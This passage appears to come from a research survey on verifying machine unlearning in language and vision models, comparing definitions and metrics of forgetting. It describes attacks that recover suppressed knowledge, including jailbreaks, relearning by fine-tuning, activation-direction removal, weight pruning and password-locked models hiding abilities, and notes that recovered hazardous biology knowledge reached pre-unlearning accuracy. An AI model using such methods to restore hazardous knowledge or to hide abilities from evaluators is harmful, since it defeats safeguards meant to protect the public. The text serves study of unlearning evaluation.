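These four layers alone give a score of 0.205 (0.862/4.196), and the full score is 0.209. The logit lens gives 0.801. Unlearning had distorted the activations enough that the output step could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's later layers still could.

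This casts doubt on claims that rest on the logit lens alone. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) applied RMU to one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and reported "genuine" removal of chemistry knowledge. Their evidence was that the probability the lens assigned to correct English answers fell from 29.4% to 1.5%. But RMU scrambles activations, so the probability may have fallen only because the lens can no longer decode them, as with Dingeto's readout.

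Lee, Kim and Jo checked the scale on Llama models of three sizes, trained with only part of the *TOFU* forget set. Leaving out a tenth of the set gave scores of 0.10 to 0.15, and leaving out half gave 0.46 to 0.50. The scale is constructed to give 0 for the original model and 1 for the reference, so those two values prove little. The middle values are averages over facts the model had learned completely and facts it had never seen. They show that the score counts missing facts correctly, but not that a score of 0.5 for a single fact means it is half gone.

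They then compared the score with 19 other metrics. In the table, "separation" is the chance that a metric correctly ranks a model trained on the forget set against one trained without it, estimated from 30 models of each kind. "Stability" is higher when the metric changes little after the weights are rounded to four bits, and when its change after one epoch of relearning is close to the reference's.

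| Metric | Separation | Stability | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

The low separation for activation similarity fits the earlier finding that a network can diverge from the reference for reasons unrelated to the knowledge it stores. The comparison used only a one-billion-parameter model and *TOFU*, which tests fine-tuned facts. These may be easier to remove than facts learned in pre-training.

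A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained with the data from those trained without it. Lee, Kim and Jo also report scores for the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, chosen without regard to this score. Six fell below the threshold, including RMU (0.667), NPO (0.619) and plain "I don't know" training (0.251). Only AltPO (0.816), which trains on plausible alternative answers, and UNDIAL (0.871), which lowers the model's scores for the correct tokens, exceeded it, but UNDIAL did very badly on membership tests.

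A single average can also hide large differences between facts. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind, such as names and book titles. Because the ratio cannot exceed 1, a model whose activations are pure noise would get a perfect score. The examiner therefore has to check separately that the model still works.

### Copying the missing features back

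*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests use in the opposite direction, by inserting features from the original model into the unlearned one. The researchers used twelve methods to make an image classifier unlearn birds. The classifier had trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large picture collection, before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features of which only a few are active at once. They picked the 20 features that best identified birds. Deleting these features lowered the original model's accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes. For each bird picture, they then changed each of these features in the unlearned model from f_unl to

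f_unl + α · (f_orig − f_unl)

where f_orig is its value in the original model and α is 10. The unlearned model's remaining layers processed the result. The table shows percentage accuracy on birds for six of the methods.

| Method | Before | Inserted at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
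| Retraining from the ImageNet checkpoint | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 46.9 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 94.0 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| EU-K (layer reset) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods only suppress the class they target, while resetting layers deletes it. They also conclude that even retraining leaves bird features from ImageNet in place.

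The formula does not support such a clear division. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in the original model. If the unlearned model has lost it completely, the formula raises it from 0 to 20, ten times its original strength. If the unlearned model still has it at 2, the difference is zero and the formula changes nothing. The test therefore boosts the feature most in models that have lost it, and the information that the picture shows a bird comes from the original model. High accuracy afterwards shows that the later layers can still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model produces such a signal.

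Low accuracy is not good evidence of deletion either. The CF-K model recognised 12.2% of birds without the insertion and almost none after the insertion at layer 8, so the insertion must have disrupted the model. EU-K resets and retrains the network's last few layers. If these layers come after the insertion point, the activations at that point are the same as in the original model, and the formula inserts nothing. The model would then score 0% even though every bird feature was intact, so it would fail the criterion of absence from the activations.

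The retrained model had seen no CIFAR-10 birds since its ImageNet training, so it had nothing from those pictures to restore. It plausibly inherited bird features from ImageNet, but testing this requires a further control, inserting the same features into a network that had never trained on birds. Jang and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

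### When two features share a direction

Removing a feature from the activations can damage others. Samanta and colleagues made two features of their small network, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same line, so the activations record only the difference B − A. An input with A at 0.3 and B at 0 looks the same along that line as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, since both give −0.3.

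Removing B's direction from the activations also removed A's, and the average squared error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Training the output to stop reporting B left the error on A at 0.0203. An unlearning method that has to protect the retain set may therefore do better by suppressing a feature than by removing it.

The conflict is less severe when the directions only partly overlap. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, a linear edit can remove B and leave A exactly as it was, but it has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least

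1 / √(1 − ρ²)

This is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5 but 7.1 for ρ = 0.99, and no such edit exists at ρ = 1 or −1. When Samanta and colleagues let training choose the directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs if they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 under the setting that did most to keep them from occurring together. The experiments did not include language models, so it is unknown how often real facts conflict in this way.

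Their network also shows how much the result can depend on the probe. After further training had shrunk B's representation, a linear probe ranked inputs with B above inputs without it 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A more flexible probe built from decision trees did so 72% of the time, but this also fell to 51% when the researchers added a little noise to the activations. B was still readable from the exact activation values, but too faint for the probe to pick up after a slight change.

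### Facts that no activation shows

A probe can also miss a fact that the model stores in full, because activations show only what the weights do with a particular prompt. Suppose a neuron adds

max(0, k − b) · v

to the activations, where k measures how strongly the prompt matches Ellinwood, b is a threshold and v is a direction that makes 1957 more likely. With k = 5 and b = 1, the neuron adds 4v. If unlearning raises b to 6, the neuron adds nothing. If no other neuron stores the year, no probe can find it in any layer, and the Unlearning Depth Score would be 1. But v is still in the weights, as plain to anyone who could interpret them as the clauses in Kodama and colleagues' small networks.

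Lee, Kim and Jo cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that unlearning by fine-tuning left the vectors stored in a language model's final layers unchanged. It mainly changed how strongly those vectors contributed to the activations.

Testing more prompts helps, because any prompt that raises k above 6 would bring the birth year back into the activations. But nobody can test every prompt. Fine-tuning on other people's birth years might also lower b again, so a relearning attack can recover a fact that every probe has missed.

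## What each definition requires a verifier to show

If no probe can detect a fact but a relearning attack recovers it, the fact is gone by one standard (whether it is absent from the activations) and still present by another (how hard it is to recover). Anyone checking a developer's claim therefore has to know which definition the developer is using. The table compares the four criteria with output silence, the weaker claim that the model no longer gives the answer. A positive finding means the tester found the knowledge or, for indistinguishability, a difference from the reference. A null finding means the tester found neither.

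| Definition | Claim | Reference model needed | Access needed | Test | A positive finding refutes | A null finding supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output silence | No prompt in an agreed range brings out the answer | None | Prompts and answers | Ask, reword, jailbreak | Silence on that range | Silence on prompts like those tried |
| Indistinguishability | The model could pass for one retrained without the data | Retrained references, ideally several | Output probabilities, or weights for the stricter version | Compare the same statistics on both | The match, whether the model shows too much or too little | A match on those statistics |
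| No information in the weights | A different answer in the data would have led to the same weights, apart from chance | None in the definition, but the test needs a control that never learned the facts | Weights and some of the unlearned facts | Retrain on some facts, test on independent ones | Removal, if the control does worse | Little information within reach of that attack |
| Cost of recovery | Recovery takes at least as much effort as teaching the reference | Retrained reference | Fine-tuning | Find the cheapest attack on each model | The claimed cost | That cost, for the attacks known so far |
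| Absence from the activations | No layer carries the fact in a readable or usable form | Retrained reference, to show what a probe finds anyway | Activations | Train probes, move activations between models | Absence from that layer | Absence for that probe and those prompts |

Someone who can only chat with a model can check the first row and part of the second. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, most published evaluations assume only chat access, and this assumption understates the threat in most real deployments.

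### Why one recovery outweighs many failures

Each claim in the table covers every prompt, attack or probe of a given kind, so a single counterexample refutes it. Suppose a model is said to have lost the birth years of 200 people, but a jailbreak gets it to pick the right year from four options for 180 of them. Guessing would get about 50 right. The years were still in the model, even if a hundred other jailbreaks had failed.

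A failed attack only limits what that attack could have recovered. Deeb and Roger tested their retrained models on two sets of 157 questions and calculated a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points. If a model scored exactly 25%, its true accuracy could be as high as 30.5%, which it would reach by knowing about 7% of the answers and guessing the rest. Ten times as many questions would narrow the margin to about 1.7 points, but adding questions can't limit what a different attack might recover.

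Recovering an answer proves that the unlearned model kept the knowledge only if the answer came from the model, and an attack can supply the answer itself. Ren and colleagues describe soft-token attacks, which add an artificial vector to the input and adjust it until the model gives the right answer. The attacker must already know the answer to do this, and the method can make a model produce facts it never learned.

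Because activations taken from the original model may contain the answer, Sharma and Trivedi also tried a direction computed from the unlearned model alone. This direction recovered part of the lost accuracy, so some of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

The model that receives the activations can also supply the fact. *TULIP* points out that in earlier experiments of this kind, the receiving model knew the fact or might have known it, so its later layers could have completed the answer by themselves. *TULIP* rules this out by inserting activations into a model that never learned the fact. The same precaution works for most attacks. If an attack also gets the answer out of a model that never learned it, success on the unlearned model doesn't show that the fact is still there.

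### How the verdict changes with the definition

Lee and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a model that did not know Korean. The student nearly passes a test that compares only the two models' outputs, but it fails a test of how much training is needed to recover the knowledge, because it relearned Korean much faster than the model it imitated.

After unlearning, Yi-6B passed every test of output silence that Xu and colleagues tried, yet relearning restored nearly all of its accuracy. The unlearned model scored 31.7 on a measure of how far its activations had drifted from the original model's, and the relearned model scored 1.0. A tester could have mistaken the large drift for removal, but the unlearned model still had the knowledge, or most of what it needed to rebuild it.

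An image classifier that Gao and colleagues retrained without one class of pictures meets the indistinguishability standard by definition, but it fails a representation test that requires a score of zero. A linear probe still identified the missing class 77% of the time on CIFAR-10. The score also depends on the readout, since it was 47% when Gao and colleagues instead assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average activations. Yong and colleagues, however, report that retraining did not leave the missing class linearly separable at all in their own CIFAR-10 experiment.

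*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) subtracts the retrained model's probe score from the unlearned model's and counts only the excess as a residue, so that the retrained model does not fail the test. By this measure, in the figures from Gao and colleagues, training on random labels leaves a residue of 15 points on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100, where the unlearned model scored 6 points below the retrained one.

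If a model reveals a birth year only when given a long password, the birth year is absent by output silence as long as nobody types the password. It is also absent by the cost of recovery if the lock withstands fine-tuning, but it is present by the information criterion, because the weights still determine it. In practice, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a locked ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow domain. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgement of how good each answer is, often worked too, though less reliably.

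The model retrained without Marta Ellinwood's document can still infer 1957 from the newspaper report. It therefore fails output silence, but it passes indistinguishability and the cost criterion automatically because it is the reference. The information criterion, as Deeb and Roger restrict it, does not apply to an answer that follows from the remaining data. Wang and colleagues would say that the model has not truly forgotten, because they require genuine unlearning to also break the connections that let a model reconstruct a fact.

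### Choosing a metric also means choosing a definition

A developer can't avoid choosing a definition by using whichever metric has performed best in a comparison. Comparing metrics requires some models for which the right verdict is already known, and that verdict depends on the definition.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve metrics on the fictional authors in *TOFU*. It trained 30 models on data that included the facts to be unlearned, some as biographies and some as questions and answers, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A metric's "faithfulness" is how reliably it ranks the first group above the second. The truth ratio scored 0.95, and the probability of a paraphrased answer scored 0.71. Lee, Kim and Jo adopted this measure to test their Unlearning Depth Score, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses it for models that process images as well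 as text.

This approach assumes that a model that never saw the data doesn't know the facts in it. That is reasonable for facts about invented authors. But when a fact can be inferred from other data, some models that never saw the original data would still know it, and a metric that correctly detected this knowledge would receive a lower score.

Neither group contains a model that has the knowledge and hides it. An output-only metric could therefore separate the two groups perfectly and still miss every case of suppression. Dorna and colleagues partly address this with a separate score for robustness to relearning and rounding, but the relearning part again uses the retrained reference as the standard for normal behavior.

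Lee, Kim and Jo changed the robustness formula. The earlier version penalised a metric only when its measure of knowledge rose after the intervention. Theirs also penalises a metric when that measure falls, because rounding can damage a model's writing without removing any knowledge. The truth ratio's overall score was 0.73 in the first study and 0.54 in the second, but the formula may not explain the whole difference because the two studies also tested different collections of unlearned models.

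The ranking of unlearning methods depends on the definition even more. Dorna and colleagues scored eight methods on forgetting (a higher score means less remaining knowledge), privacy (measured by membership inference attacks), and usefulness. The table shows two of the methods.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
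| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference ranked first of the eight methods on forgetting but last overall. It forgot so much more than the reference model that membership attacks could easily tell the two apart, and because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one low component is enough to make it low. A developer who only wanted the model to stop producing the material would therefore choose gradient difference, but SimNPO would be the choice if the model also had to resemble the reference.

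### Two ways to match definitions to purposes

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, matches the depth of unlearning to the attacker's access. At the lowest level, *behavioral suppression*, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompting, which is enough against people who can only send prompts and do not try very hard. *Representation-level attenuation* weakens the knowledge inside the model. This makes attacks harder for people who know more, such as the model's architecture or that it has undergone unlearning, and who may try to restore the knowledge by training the model on a small dataset. *True forgetting* makes the model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. According to the survey, it is the only level that offers any protection against someone with full access to the weights.

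The survey then assigns a minimum level to each kind of material. Copyrighted text needs behavioral suppression, memorized personal data needs attenuation, and hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors need true forgetting. It concludes that none of the reviewed methods achieves true forgetting.

Ren and colleagues' *SoK* paper (June 2025) nearly reverses this order. It suggests that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering out harmful knowledge may require only suppression. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ren and colleagues start from what a developer owes the person making the request, while the survey starts from what an attacker can do. Personal data matters more under the developer's obligations because a person may have a legal right to its deletion, and hazardous knowledge matters more when considering attackers because determined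 people will look for it.

Meeting a higher level in the survey does not always mean meeting the lower ones. The retrained model that infers Ellinwood's birth year meets the highest level, true forgetting, but fails the lowest, behavioral suppression, because it gives the year to anyone who asks. A developer may need both levels or only one.

### A deletion request

Ellinwood's request concerns her data, so the natural standard is a model trained without her document. She cannot check this herself because she has neither the weights nor a reference model.

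*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes methods that need only the model's outputs. One approach is to plant a marker in the data before training, such as a trigger that causes an unusual prediction or a watermark that only the data's owner can detect with a key. If the marker's effect disappears after unlearning, that counts as a sign of deletion, but a developer could get the same result by suppressing the marker. In another approach, the data to be deleted keeps a hidden trigger inactive, so the trigger starts working once the data's influence is gone. This gives the tester a positive signal, but any edit that cancelled the data's effect on the outputs might also produce it. All of these methods require someone to have prepared the data before training, which few people who request deletion will have done.

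Evidence about the developer's procedure may therefore be more useful to her than tests of the finished model. If she wants nobody to learn her birth year from the model, she must also ask that the model not reveal it, because even a perfect deletion would leave the newspaper report in place.

### A chatbot that must not reproduce a song

Here the only goal is to stop the model from reproducing the song, and a verifier does not need a retrained reference model. Removing everything the model knows about the song would be a mistake, because the model should still be able to tell users what it is about.

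Jha and colleagues test this by sliding a window over the lyrics, giving the model 100 characters at a time and calculating the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. They count a passage as extractable if that probability is at least 0.001. They use a separate set of 12,088 questions to test whether the model retains knowledge of what happens in the songs and books, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

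The threshold is a policy choice. A passage just below it would still have about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts, so a service with millions of users might want a stricter threshold.

Even this modest goal is hard to meet without suppressing other text. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues chose the forget set by keyword search in a pre-training corpus and applied SimNPO to six models. On average, the number of extractable passages fell by 21% for the works targeted for suppression and by 23% for other works. The models' scores on the factual questions fell by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers used the test passages themselves as the forget set, the models almost stopped producing the targeted continuations, but they also stopped producing many others, and some lost general abilities.

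### Dangerous facts in a model served online

When a developer keeps the weights private, an attacker can send prompts and perhaps pay for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning is unavailable, output silence is enough as long as it holds against people who search hard for a way around it. Testing with ordinary questions provides very little evidence of that. The developer should expect attackers to know which unlearning method it used and to adapt to it. Current evaluations don't include such attackers, according to the July 2026 survey.

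If the developer sells fine-tuning, the relevant standard becomes how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge, as the case of Yi-6B shows. The developer could instead restrict what customers may train on, but then the tester has to examine that restriction as well as the model.

The survey's requirement of true forgetting seems too strong for this case. It applies the same requirement to hazardous knowledge for every attacker, from a casual user to someone with full access, although it also says that the choice of method should depend on the deployment. A private model with no fine-tuning service is not exposed to the attackers who make true forgetting necessary.

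### The same facts in a model with public weights

Anyone who downloads the weights can try every attack in this literature as often as they like. The survey summarises results from Łucki and colleagues showing that recovering the knowledge may be easy. Removing certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the entire effect of unlearning, and pruning them restored at least ten percentage points of accuracy for every method tested.

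For such a model, the developer should show at least that recovering the facts with the strongest available attacks takes as much work as teaching them to a model that never had them. Showing that the weights contain no information about the facts would be better, because that would also hold against attacks not yet invented. Even then, an attacker who already has the dangerous material could train the model on it. The survey therefore goes too far in describing true forgetting as a defence against all attackers, because forgetting can deny them only the knowledge that the model would have supplied.

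### Is suppression good enough?

Ren and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently remove knowledge from a large language model. Training spreads a document's effect over a vast number of weights, where it mixes with the effects of everything else, and reversing the loss does not necessarily reverse those changes. True removal might require tracing which weights the document influenced and undoing its effect on them without harming the rest of the model. There is also no conclusive test for successful removal.

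Their experiments support this doubt by comparing *TOFU*-style data that a model had unlearned, kept or never seen. After gradient ascent, the activations for the kept and never-seen data still resembled each other, while those for the unlearned data had moved far away. A model that had really lost the unlearned data should process it like never-seen data, but this model apparently detected it and used it as a signal to answer badly. The model often failed ordinary questions as well when they appeared next to unlearned ones.

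Ren and colleagues argue that removal may not be necessary in practice. If a model no longer reproduces the material under the expected conditions of use, a company has what it needs and may reasonably prefer methods designed for suppression. They still want removal to remain a central goal of research. Deeb and Roger similarly concede that safety may not require removal.

Suppression also has the advantage that an outsider can check it without the weights or a reference model, by testing that the model does not output the knowledge over a stated range of prompts. A developer who promises suppression and delivers it is more honest than one who claims removal based on the same tests.

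The objection to a standard based on "expected use" is that it leaves out attackers, who matter most when the knowledge is dangerous. Deeb and Roger still prefer to aim for removal because a standard that is sufficient in principle is of little practical help if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. Removal is also hard to verify, but a model that came close to it would retain less of that knowledge for a jailbreak to expose.

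How much weight this reply deserves depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A fan who gets a chatbot to reproduce a song's chorus does little damage, and the developer can fix the gap the next day. A user who extracts instructions for spreading a pathogen, even once, could do far more. Suppression can still be a reasonable part of the defence if the developer also monitors requests, blocks suspicious users and can withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer rely on any of these measures.
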